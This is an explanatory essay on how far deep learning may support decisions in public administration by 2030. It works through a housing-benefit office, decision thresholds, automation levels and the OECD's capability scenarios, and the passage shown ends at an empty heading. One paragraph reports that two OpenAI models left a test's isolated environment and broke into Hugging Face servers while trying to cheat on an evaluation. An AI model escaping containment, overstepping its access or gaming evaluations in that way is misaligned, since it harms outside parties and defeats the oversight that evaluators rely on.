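# Whether deep learning by 2030 can support intelligent decision making short of superintelligence

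## Deep learning, public administration and the question about 2030

Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on data, so that they learn patterns instead of following rules written by hand. It underlies the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Public administration is the work government bodies do to carry out law and policy, from deciding on a single benefit or permit to planning for a whole country. Forecasters disagree widely on whether, by about 2030, deep learning systems will be good enough to support the decisions these bodies make while falling short of superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the most capable people in nearly all cognitive domains.

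A claim for housing benefit, a means-tested payment towards rent, illustrates the work involved. A tenant who has lost her job fills in a form and uploads a tenancy agreement, a bank statement and some payslips, one of them photographed at an angle. An officer uses these to work out the rent, who lives in the flat and what money comes in, then applies the rules on income, savings and other adults in the household. Some claims get a second look because they show signs of error or fraud. The officer then decides the claim and writes to the tenant with the amount and the reasons. The tenant may challenge the decision.

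An AI system could be used at any of these points. It could read the crooked payslip and copy the figures into the file, check the claim against the rules, attach a risk score, draft the letter or even make the award. The system gives decision support as long as an officer considers the claim before anything takes effect. If nobody looks at the case before the money is paid or withheld, the officer's employer has delegated the decision to the system.

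### How a deep learning system comes to do such things

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in the photographed payslip. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable parameters called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the result and passes it on. The final layer outputs numbers such as a probability for each digit that might be in the net pay box. At first the weights are random, so the output is meaningless.

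Developers train the network by showing it examples with known answers and measuring its error. A formula called the loss function expresses the error as one number, L. A method called backpropagation then calculates how L would change if each weight changed slightly. Training changes each weight w to w − η · ∂L/∂w, a small step in the direction that lowers the error, where η sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this an enormous number of times. The weights settle into values that pick out sevens, even badly photographed ones, without anyone specifying what a seven looks like. An inspector usually could not point to a single weight as the reason the network recognised a seven.

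A language model is first trained by the same procedure on a different task, in a stage called pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text and train the network to predict, at each point, the next word or piece of a word. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a lease reads "the tenant shall pay the rent in advance". If the network gave "advance" a probability of 0.2, the loss at that point is about 1.6. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, the loss is about 0.2. Because the correct next word is already in the text, nobody has to label the data, and developers can use almost any amount of it. To lower the loss across all that text, the network has to learn grammar, a great many facts and the style of official letters.

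Pretraining takes so much computing power that most public bodies cannot afford it. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) cites reports that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 25,000 specialised chips running for about 100 days. At $10,000 each, the chips alone would cost $250 million. A city that wants a language model will rent one or adapt one that somebody else has published.

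After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions, and for some years they have also used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This works best where answers are easy to check reliably, as in mathematics or in computer code that has to pass a test. In a housing claim, a program can check whether someone added up the award correctly, but not whether the tenant had a good reason for reporting a change in her income three weeks late. It is still an open question how far skill gained on checkable problems carries over to questions of judgement, and how well deep learning can support decision making by 2030 depends a good deal on the answer.

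Models trained in this way do better when they write out long working before they answer, which takes extra computation each time they are used. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, summarises the view of an international expert panel that increases in data and computation drove the main advances of the past five years, but that both are running into limits and the frontier is shifting towards reasoning and computation at the time of answering. For a benefits office, quality therefore depends partly on how much it pays per case. The office can give hard claims more computation than easy ones, provided that a person or system can tell them apart.

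An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that carries out a task in several steps with little human input. The software around the model lets it issue commands, such as a query to the rent register or a request to the tenant for a missing page. Each result comes back as text, and the model continues from there until the task is done or a limit stops it. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) argue that supervision therefore has to change from judging finished outputs to monitoring a process while it runs. Their example from government is still modest. Estonia is upgrading its public-service chatbot, Bürokratt, so that a language model can query the state's data systems to handle complex questions, and hopes the chatbot will one day coordinate the agents of different agencies.

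### Written rules and learned patterns

Much government automation involves no learning. Analysts and programmers turn a regulation into code, such as a rule that sets the award to zero if income exceeds the limit, and the software applies the same code to every claim. Rystrøm and colleagues give benefit administration as the standard example of such hand-coded systems and name the eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California. They sort the systems that people call AI into five types, which would fit into the housing claim roughly as follows.

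| Type | Where its behaviour comes from | Possible part in a housing claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Rules that people write in code | Calculating the award |
| Glass-box | Patterns learned from data, in a form that experts can inspect | A simple risk score with visible weights |
| Black-box | Patterns learned from data for one task, in a form that resists inspection | Reading figures off a photographed payslip |
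| General-purpose | Broad pretraining, then adaptation or plain instructions | Summarising the file, drafting the letter |
| Agentic | A general-purpose system with tools, acting over many steps | Chasing missing documents and assembling the file |

Deep learning begins at the black-box row. Most of the current excitement is about the two rows below it, but many offices still make the award itself using something like the top row.

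Hand-coded systems can be traceable and still be wrong. The American eligibility platforms typically failed because programmers coded a rule wrongly or distorted the policy when translating it into software. Even a faithfully coded rule can do harm. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses benefits to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months, which may exclude women on maternity leave even though sex appears nowhere in the code. An official can at least find the line responsible and change it.

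Faults are harder to find in learned systems. The problem is mildest in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a statistical formula with one coefficient per factor, so an auditor can see what pushes a score up. Amazon's abandoned system for screening job applicants was harder to audit. It learned from ten years of CVs to mark down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports. The bias was spread across many weak signals, with no single rule to remove, so finding it meant testing how the system behaved.

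Administrative law in most democracies requires public bodies to give reasons for decisions of consequence, including the one in the letter to the tenant. When a hand-coded system refuses the claim, the reason is the rule it applied, but when a deep network contributed, any explanation produced afterwards only approximates what happened inside it. A language model can also write fluent, convincing reasons that had nothing to do with how the result came about. If an officer signs a letter containing such reasons, the tenant may appeal against them without being able to challenge the actual basis of the decision.

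These distinctions also matter when reading the evidence. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 influential papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025 and found that researchers commonly left the type of system unstated, motivated a study with one type and then examined another, or drew broader conclusions than their case allowed. A rule engine that has paid benefits correctly for twenty years is poor evidence that a language model will do so, and a scandal over a risk score does not settle whether a language model should read payslips.

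### Narrow and general systems, and the time horizon

A narrow system does one task, or a few closely related ones, that its makers built or trained it to do. A network that reads digits off payslips, for example, cannot draft a letter. A general system can do many tasks, including ones its makers never listed, and often needs only new instructions, not new training, to switch between them. The same language model can summarise a tenant's file and compare two planning objections.

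A general model can handle many kinds of task without matching a person or doing them all equally well. Models now beat human baselines on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), but those results are a weak guide to how well a model will serve the public at a town hall. For example, New York City's MyCity, a chatbot for business owners that ran on outside companies' general models, wrongly told people that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues draw the lesson that an agency must test a general model on its own task and its own law, however well the model does on the supplier's tests. They add that no existing evaluation accurately measures what AI agents can do in administrative work.

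Forecasters need some common measure of progress all the same, and many use the time horizon, which the research organisation METR introduced. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Researchers take a set of tasks, time skilled people on them, run the system on the same tasks and fit a curve of success against length. In a simple version the chance of success on a task of length t is

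p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is four hours and b is 1. The system then completes half of the tasks that take a person four hours. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h/4, so its 80% time horizon is only one hour.

A time horizon measures how long tasks take a person. A system with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, and the figure does not mean that it can work unattended for four hours. The horizon also depends on the tasks chosen. METR's come largely from software work, where a test can usually show whether the job is done, and a four-hour programming problem may have little in common with four hours spent on a disputed tenancy.

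### How 2030 became the date

People were discussing AI and government in 2030 before the language models that now dominate the discussion existed. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) was the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that convenes an expert panel every five years. The seventeen-member panel, led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, asked what AI would do in a typical North American city by 2030. Government was not one of the eight domains it covered, but several of them included government uses of AI. Illinois was already using predictive models to find pregnant women at risk of a bad outcome, and Cincinnati was using them to choose which properties to inspect. The panel expected cities and federal agencies to rely heavily on surveillance cameras, drones, fraud detection and predictive policing by 2030.

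On 10 October 2018 the IBM Center for The Business of Government, a research centre attached to IBM, released *Government for the Future* (2018), a book of essays that looked ahead to 2040. In *Visions of Government in 2040*, the centre's shorter version of the book's chapter on AI, Bray divided the future into three periods. From 2020 to 2025 specialised applications would support information and logistics. They would answer citizens' questions, review applications before an official approved them, and make a first pass at legal and financial checks. From 2025 to 2030 AI would spread into all operations, including functions related to decisions, and officials would try out policies on "digital twins", computer models of real assets or social interactions. After 2030 government would respond to each citizen's needs, and a coordinating AI would assign tasks to volunteers.

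The boundary at 2030 probably has little significance. Darrell West's chapter on the federal workforce, as the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2019) presented it, uses the same three periods, so they look like the book's common frame rather than the result of anyone's analysis of AI. Bray gave no probabilities, so his chapter is closer to a scenario, a description of a possible future, than to a forecast that could be scored.

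Parts of both works are now out of date. The 2016 panel saw no "general purpose" AI and believed that each application took years of specialised research, which is no longer true now that language models exist. The National Academy of Public Administration cites a count by the US Government Accountability Office in which uses of generative AI (systems that produce text or images) at eleven federal agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. A counted use may be large or trivial, but nobody spent years researching each one.

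The panel also thought people would probably keep to what machines did less well, including complex reasoning and creative expression. The third AI100 panel, whose report came out on 10 November 2026 according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), takes nearly the opposite view. In Smith's summary, AI is already transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, all once thought beyond its reach, at a pace that few people predicted. The first panel had expected gradual advance without sudden jumps. That forecast has proved less accurate than the panel's reservation that small improvements in technique, computing power or data could occasionally produce something game-changing.

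The panel was perhaps half right about deep learning itself. It expected practitioners to discover the "inevitable limitations" of systems that learn everything from end to end, and to return to older methods. Instead, for most of the decade, larger networks with more data kept producing better results. But an agent that calls a hand-coded benefit calculator, instead of doing the sum itself, combines learned and traditional software in a way that is close to what the panel had in mind.

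Physical machines have disappointed by comparison. The panel thought that self-driving transport would soon be commonplace and would eliminate traffic jams, and Bray expected autonomous fire and emergency vehicles between 2025 and 2030. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in a number of cities, but traffic jams remain. Paperwork has turned out to be easier for AI than driving, which counts against the 2016 forecasts and is significant for public administration because so much of its work is paperwork.

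The panel's reassurance about safety is also out of date. It did not think near-term systems were likely to choose on their own to do harm. Infobae reports that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left the isolated environment of a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for publishing AI models, without anyone ordering them to. The models were trying to cheat on an evaluation and had no settled plan to hurt anybody. Still, an agency about to give an AI agent access to its benefit records should not rely on the panel's 2016 assessment.

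Bray seems to have predicted the right kinds of change for 2020 to 2025. His next step, AI in all operations by 2030, is much larger, and the available counts provide little evidence about it. A 2024 federal inventory cited by the National Academy of Public Administration listed nearly 1,800 AI uses across 37 agencies, but it does not show how many decisions any of them affected. Even for the 2030s, Bray expected a person to make the final decision on an application, though he did not claim that machines would be unable to do so.

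## What an intelligent decision consists of

An officer who makes the final decision on a housing claim may contribute most of that decision or almost none of it. Suppose a tenant receives housing benefit and, shortly before her next payment, a data match turns up a wage from an employer she never mentioned. The office has to establish the facts, such as whether the wage is hers and which month it belongs to. It has to estimate what it cannot look up, above all how likely it is that the payment is improper. It also has to weigh outcomes, because withholding money she is entitled to and paying money she is not entitled to are both mistakes, and probably not equally bad. It must do all this before it chooses whether to pay, stop the payment or ask her about the wage. The choice takes effect only if it comes from someone with the authority to bind her.

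Authority differs from the other components because it does not depend on skill. *Bureaucracy* (Raso and Adelmant, 2024) describes bureaucracy as a form of organisation that distributes the state's decision-making power among tiers of civil servants and others. A tired officer who has misread the file can therefore stop the tenant's payment, while her neighbour cannot, though the neighbour may know far more about her income.

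Deep learning is most useful for finding facts and making predictions. *Augmenting organizational decision-making with deep learning algorithms* (Shrestha, Krishna and von Krogh, 2020) cites research showing that it excels at extracting patterns and making accurate predictions from images, text and video, which older software handled badly. In the paper's example of fraud control at financial institutions, the system picks out suspicious transactions and managers decide what to do about them. Facts are not always easy to separate from judgement, though. A model can count the nights that the tenant's boyfriend spends in the flat, but whether four nights a week make him a member of her household is a question of law. The model can at best learn how officers have answered it before.

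A system can also apply weights that somebody assigns to outcomes, or imitate the weights implicit in old decisions. Once the probabilities and weights are fixed, choosing is a simple calculation. Training cannot give a system authority, but a legislature can attach legal effect to its output, and Raso and Adelmant already count decision-making software among the actors that apply legal rules to people. A statute could therefore give a crude system the power to decide, while a system that outperforms every human officer has none.

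### Routine decisions and new ones

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1960), in *The New Science of Management Decision*, distinguished programmed from non-programmed decisions. Management textbooks still teach the distinction. According to O'Reilly's *How Does a Manager Make Programmed Decisions?*, a decision is programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and someone has worked out a specific approach to it. In its example, a mechanic scratches a customer's wheel rim, and the manager knows what to do because the garage has a standard way of dealing with damage. A programmed decision need not involve a computer. Non-programmed decisions are new, and somebody has to think them through.

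LibreTexts' *Programmed and Nonprogrammed Decisions* points out that programmed decisions are not necessarily easy. Working out the award for a household with a lodger, two part-time jobs and a student son may take an hour, but rules exist for all of it. If a flood makes three hundred tenants homeless and destroys the rent register, the office must make a decision that no written procedure covers, even if the right answer turns out to be simple.

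Deep learning blurs the boundary Simon drew. Conventional software needs both textbook conditions, repetition and a worked-out procedure. A network trained on old cases needs the repetition but not the procedure, so it can learn to spot an altered payslip even if experienced officers cannot explain how they do it. A language model can attempt a task that has never come up before, but the office then has no record of how often the model gets that task right. Simon's distinction therefore still helps show where an office can check the results.

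Simon's other idea, bounded rationality, is that people rarely find the best option because they have limited information, time and capacity to calculate. Instead they "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. Simon thought machines could do the same. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Public Sector Decision Making* (Alexander, 2022) recounts how, in 1956, Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist, a program that used rules of thumb to search for proofs. It proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, one of them more elegantly than the book did.

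Alexander treats people and AI systems as comparable decision makers, each limited by its own nature. An officer with sixty files on her desk may skim the bank statements. A model can read every line, but it may lack the information that the tenant's employer always pays late, which the officer remembers from last year. Replacing her judgement with the model's removes some limits and introduces others. A fair comparison is between the model and the officer as she actually works, including her caseload.

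### Discretion and when a machine suits the task

In law, discretion is the room an official has to choose between several lawful outcomes, such as recovering an overpayment from a tenant or writing it off because the tenant is ill. Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019), in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, use the word more broadly, for any task that requires a nontrivial decision. They define "artificial discretion" as using AI to augment or automate administrative discretion. They see room for improvement because officials predict badly, decide differently from one another, tire, show bias and sometimes take bribes, and because they cost a lot to employ for semi-routine work.

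The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Risk Management in the AI Era* turns their framework into advice for managers. In that version, the discretion a task requires depends on the uncertainty in carrying it out, and largely determines how an agency should use AI.

| Discretion | Frontline tasks | Tasks higher up | Suggested use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Data entry, licences and permits | Facilities, statutory obligations | Automation |
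| Medium | Foster care placements, sentencing, parole | Hiring, policy formulation | Decision support, prediction |
| High | Emergency response | Strategic planning, crisis management | Producing new data, simplifying complex data, finding relationships |

Young and colleagues add that automation pays when volume is high, because building a system is expensive and each further case costs almost nothing. It may also make sense when the quality of decisions varies widely between officials. If data are scarce or success is hard to define, they recommend decision support instead. They admit that nobody knows at what level of discretion people start to do better than machines, and they wrote before general language models became widespread, so any boundary based on 2019 capabilities needs redrawing. The IBM Center's case against automating emergency response is less dated, since much of it concerns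 accountability. After a disaster, people want a human to answer for the response, whether or not it was adequate.

The framework is rough in places. It puts permits in the low-discretion row, yet Young and colleagues' own article lists permit applications among semi-routine tasks that require some discretion. Both can be right, because permits range from putting a skip on the road to opening a nightclub under a block of flats. More seriously, uncertainty is a poor guide to harm, since stopping a rent payment may follow a routine procedure and still leave a family homeless.

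Lawyers disagree about how far discretion can coexist with automation. Covilla, in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, finds that EU, US and Spanish rules do not prohibit AI in discretionary decisions. Covilla thinks AI is suitable when the power involves correlations, provided that agencies adapt their duties of care and reason-giving and courts adapt their review. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that an algorithm is not itself a site of discretion, and that it can restrict discretion which the legislature meant an official to exercise. The preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* is more pessimistic, warning that tools built on statistical regularities can obscure who is responsible and mishandle unusual cases. Much of this disagreement is about whether agencies would meet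 conditions like Covilla's in practice.

When frontline staff lose discretion, it usually passes to someone else. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) argues generally that AI redistributes discretion across institutional levels and professional roles. Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) compared health insurance auditing with policing and found no consistent relationship between how computerised an organisation was and how AI affected discretion there. They also suggest that AI may speed up the shift to "system-level" bureaucracy, in which the system's design settles much of what frontline staff used to decide. In the housing office, an analyst who spends an afternoon setting the risk score at which payments stop may exercise more discretion than an officer does in a year of work.

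### When a prediction is enough

Some decisions need only a forecast, while others depend on what an action will cause. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two people. One sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. She needs to know only how likely rain is, since the umbrella will not affect the weather. The other faces a drought and is thinking of paying for a rain dance, so he needs to know whether rain dances cause rain.

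Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of a small change in the action on the payoff is

dπ/dX₀ = (∂π/∂X₀)(Y) + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term is the direct value of the action, given the outcome Y. An umbrella is useful in rain but not in sunshine, so calculating this term requires predicting Y. The second term contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating that requires causal evidence. The second term is zero for the umbrella because carrying one doesn't affect the rain, and the first is zero for the rain dance because its only value is in bringing rain. Many policies involve both terms.

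Stopping a suspicious housing payment is much like taking an umbrella, because stopping the payment does not change whether the claim was improper, just as the umbrella does not change whether it rains. A debt adviser, however, is sent to change whether a tenant is evicted, so a model could rank tenants perfectly by their risk of eviction and still be a bad guide to where the adviser should go. The tenant at the top of the list may owe two years' rent and be beyond the adviser's help, while someone halfway down might keep her flat after one phone call to the landlord. Kleinberg and colleagues count targeting help at high-risk young people as a prediction problem, but a prediction is sufficient there only if the help works at least as well for those at higher risk.

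Their main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people. Surgery is painful and recovery takes months, so it does little for a patient who dies within the year. They trained a model on 65,395 patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on another 32,695. On average only 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, the paper's table gives a death rate of 43.5%. (The text says 56%, but only the table's figure fits the statement that this group accounted for a tenth of all futile operations.)

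The researchers then simulated giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to eligible patients at lower risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, or between three and four for each futile operation avoided. The researchers found no sign, in visits for joint pain, physical therapy or injections, that the riskiest patients had the most to gain from surgery.

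The simulation assumes that the world otherwise stays as it was. Prediction is simple in a stable environment because anyone can test a program on fresh data, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business article that draws on the economist Susan Athey. But offices change their environment when they act on predictions. In *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems*, Jessica (2025) presents her joint argument with Lydia Liu, Deb Raji, Angela Zhou and others that a prediction system in use is in effect a policy intervention, because it changes how decision makers operate. Stopping one payment does not change whether that claim was improper, but a policy of stopping payments will change who applies, what people declare and how carefully officers read the files. A prediction trained on last year's claims contains no information about those effects.

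### How likely is likely enough

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the decision maker knows the payoff. A benefits office usually has to settle it first. Let p be the probability that a payment is improper. Let cFP be the cost of stopping a proper payment (a false positive) and cFN the cost of making an improper one (a false negative). If the office stops the payment, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) · cFP. If it pays, the expected cost is p · cFN. Stopping is better when

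(1 − p) · cFP < p · cFN.

Adding p · cFP to both sides gives cFP < p · (cFP + cFN), so the office should stop the payment only when

p > cFP / (cFP + cFN).

Suppose wrongly stopping a payment does 4 units of harm, because the tenant may fall behind with her rent, and missing an improper payment does 1. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, and here it is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If the probability that the payment is improper is 0.7, stopping it has an expected harm of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and paying it has an expected harm of 0.7, so the office should pay, even though the payment is more likely improper than not. At 0.9, the expected harms are 0.4 for stopping and 0.9 for paying, so the office should stop the payment.

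A finance ministry might count both errors equally and stop payments above 0.5, while a tenants' association might count a wrongful stop as twenty times worse and insist on about 0.95. They could accept every probability from the same model and still disagree about thousands of tenants. More accuracy would not settle this disagreement, because new evidence changes the probabilities and not the threshold. If another bank statement raises one tenant's probability from 0.7 to 0.95, for example, the decision for her may change, but the threshold does not. Perfect prediction would make every probability either 0 or 1, so the relative weight of the two errors would no longer affect this choice, but an office cannot count on perfect prediction when its files lack a fact it needs.

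The office also can't simply learn from old decisions how bad each kind of error is. If officers have tended to stop payments at a probability of about 0.6, they have acted as if a wrongful stop were one and a half times as bad as a missed one. That may have been their considered view, or their manager may have had a savings target. A language model can suggest a ratio, but the office still has to decide whether to adopt it, and people disagree about the aims of policy as well as its means.

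In the joint replacement example, the decision depends heavily on the ratio of harms. If denying surgery to a patient who would have lived were as bad as operating on one who soon dies, the threshold would be 0.5, and even the riskiest 1% of patients, with a death rate of 43.5%, would fall below it as a group. The proposal makes sense because another patient gets the operation, but the calculation should include the objection of the person who has to wait as well as that benefit.

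The IBM Center recommends that agencies set acceptable rates for both kinds of error before trying a tool, and then compare the tool with existing practice in small, preferably controlled, experiments. The formula also requires calibrated probabilities, so that about eight in ten of the payments scored at 0.8 are improper.

The rule compares only the options someone has included. Suppose that phoning the tenant has an expected cost of 0.3 and always settles the matter. Phoning then has a lower expected cost than paying whenever p is above 0.3, and a lower one than stopping whenever p is below 0.925. Between those values the officer should phone, and the threshold of 0.8 no longer matters. Someone had to think of phoning, and in an unfamiliar case, finding a third option may be the most intelligent part of the decision.

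### From support to delegation

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses a ten-level scale for how much of a choice a machine takes over. In the housing office, the levels would look roughly like this.

| Level | What happens when a payment looks improper |
|---|---|
| 1 | The officer deals with it unaided |
| 2 | The system lists all the possible responses |
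| 3 | The system narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | The system recommends one, such as stopping the payment |
| 5 | The system stops the payment if the officer approves |
| 6 | The system stops the payment unless the officer objects in time |
| 7 | The system stops the payment and then informs the officer |
| 8 | The system stops the payment and informs the officer only if she asks |
| 9 | The system stops the payment and informs the officer only if its program selects the case for reporting |
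| 10 | The system stops the payment and the officer has no part in it |

Up to level 5, nothing happens until a person acts. From level 7, the office has delegated the decision. At level 6, whether it has delegated the decision depends on whether the officer looks at the case before time runs out.

The 2000 model also divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. An office might fully automate the reading of payslips but keep the selection of an action at level 4. Acquiring and analysing information correspond roughly to facts and predictions. The model has no separate stage for weighing outcomes, which matters more in a benefits office than in a cockpit, where everyone wants the aircraft to land safely.

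More automation does not always mean less human control, though a single scale can suggest that it does. A system that reads four hundred pages and highlights the one inconsistent date may help the officer understand the case better. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with a colleague's criticism that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that predictions differ from real-life observations. The levels are much more useful for describing who is supposed to do what than for predicting what people will do.

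### The official who accepts everything

Suppose an officer receives eighty recommendations each morning and approves them all without opening a file. The system has found the facts and estimated the risk, and whoever set the threshold has weighed the outcomes. The officer contributes only her authority, although on paper the office is at level 5 and she makes every decision. Nobody has considered the tenant's case before the payment stops, so the decision has in fact been delegated.

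Heads of department have always signed letters they have not read, but a caseworker has usually read the file behind such a letter, and the tenant's lawyer can ask her what she made of it. With the officer's eighty approvals, there may be no one who has read the files and can answer the lawyer's questions.

A better defence is that the officer might be right to trust the system. If it has an excellent record and reading every file would delay payments to people who need them, approving everything could be a sensible policy. But that policy delegates a whole class of cases, so someone with the power to delegate them should adopt it openly, after considering what happens to the tenants whose cases the system gets wrong. A frontline officer rarely has that power, and where the law gives her discretion over individual cases, she may not be exercising it at all.

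A manager cannot tell from the log of approvals which kind of officer she is, because one who reads every file carefully and agrees with every recommendation leaves the same record. The difference is whether she would have decided differently had the file been different, which the manager can test by slipping in some recommendations with obvious errors and checking whether she catches them. Actual practice is more varied than these two extremes. *From Satisficing to Artificing*, a study based on interviews with users of one American and two British tools, proposes the word "artificing" to bridge the usual opposition between distrusting an algorithm and relying on it too much.

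The fault may lie with the officer's employer. The IBM Center warns that a support tool can effectively replace the people it is meant to help if their employer punishes them for departing from the tool's recommendations. An officer who has to write a page of justification only when she disagrees with the tool will soon learn to approve what it recommends.

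## How capable AI systems are forecast to be by 2030

Forecasters disagree about how good the best AI systems will be by 2030. This matters because an officer has more reason to approve a system's recommendations as the system improves. The most detailed account of the possibilities comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly high-income countries. Its working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios for mid-2030, based on a review of research, interviews with nine technical experts and extensions of past trends. It gives no probabilities for the scenarios. Its evidence stops at October 2025, so the scenarios can be tested against events since then.

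### Four scenarios and nine indicators

In the "progress stalls" scenario, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Companies have made them easier to use and built them into more software, but the systems still invent facts and lose track of long tasks. People have to write detailed instructions, supply the context and review the results. Hobbs and colleagues compare this plateau with passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

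In the "progress slows" scenario, AI systems are useful assistants that quickly complete clearly defined tasks that would take a person hours or days. People still define the tasks and review important decisions. The slowdown is compared to that in antibiotics, which researchers discovered in large numbers from the 1940s to the 1960s and then much more slowly, once they had made the easy discoveries.

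In the "progress continues" scenario, systems can do many professional tasks that would take a person about a month, if the work is entirely digital. People set the direction and limits, and the systems act with considerable freedom within them. In the "progress accelerates" scenario, systems match or surpass people at most or all cognitive work and can revise their own strategic goals when circumstances change.

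In the "progress slows" scenario, a housing officer could give an AI assistant one tenant's file and review the decision it drafts. In the "progress continues" scenario, her manager could have an AI system clear a backlog of four hundred reported income changes, after setting limits on which payments it may alter.

Hobbs and colleagues score each scenario on nine capability indicators that the OECD developed with AI researchers and psychologists. The OECD still describes the indicators as a beta version. Each indicator runs from 1 to 5, where 5 means roughly human level.

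| Indicator | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
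| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The last two rows hardly matter in a benefits office, but metacognition matters a great deal because it covers how well a system checks its own reasoning, judges its confidence and picks out relevant information. If a system detects that the file does not show whose wage the data match found, it can suggest phoning the tenant. Otherwise it will choose between paying and stopping the benefit on evidence that supports neither. Social interaction stays at 3 even in the "progress continues" scenario, so an officer might still be better suited to interview a frightened tenant.

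The scores are illustrative, and small gains don't show up in whole numbers. Capabilities may also advance unevenly, so Hobbs and colleagues add variants. In one variant of the stall scenario, systems improve only at narrow work such as coding, mathematics and decision support for legal processes. In "forgetful AI", a variant of "progress continues", systems reason well but fail at tasks that require lasting learning after training. Such a system could apply the income rules flawlessly but not learn, over months of cases, that a certain employer always pays late.

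### From minutes of work to weeks

The OECD scenarios also come with time horizons, here at a 50% success rate. If h₀ is the starting horizon and d is the doubling time in months, the horizon after m months is

h = h₀ · 2^(m/d).

For software in the "progress continues" scenario, Hobbs and colleagues start from a task length of 137 minutes and double it every seven months, the trend METR had observed. The 56 months from October 2025 to June 2030 allow eight doublings, which gives 35,072 minutes (137 × 2⁸) and matches the paper's figure of 24 days.

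The paper's days are 24 hours long, since it counts a month as 43,830 minutes. Its 24 days are therefore 576 hours of work, or 72 eight-hour working days. Reading the figure as five weeks of work would understate it by more than half. The 14 days for web navigation are 42 working days.

| Scenario | Rule for extending the trend | Software tasks, mid-2030 | Web tasks, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | The horizon doubles once and then stops growing | 4 hours | 4 minutes |
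| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 1 hour |
| Continues | The doubling time stays the same | 24 days | 14 days |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over 1 month | Over 1 month |

The web figure is more sensitive to its assumptions than the software figure. It starts from 2.5 minutes and needs about thirteen doublings at five months each. If each doubling took six months, the same period would yield about three days, not fourteen. The software figure depends heavily on its starting point. The paper's text gives 217 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Starting from there would put the result past one month, where Hobbs and colleagues stop because they doubt that the measure still means much.

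The formula behind "Progress accelerates" gives an infinite horizon after a finite time. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months. Hobbs and colleagues admit that the 10% is fairly arbitrary. The scenario would arrive in 2027 with 30% and in 2034 with 3%.

The nine experts mostly expected performance in 2030 to fall within "progress slows" or "progress continues", though all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. They expected faster progress on well-defined, static tasks, such as those in mathematics and programming, and slower progress on open-ended, interactive and highly social tasks that are hard to check. A disputed claim can involve both kinds of task, since calculating the award is well defined but finding out why a tenant's account of her household keeps changing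 is not.

### Two other official outlooks

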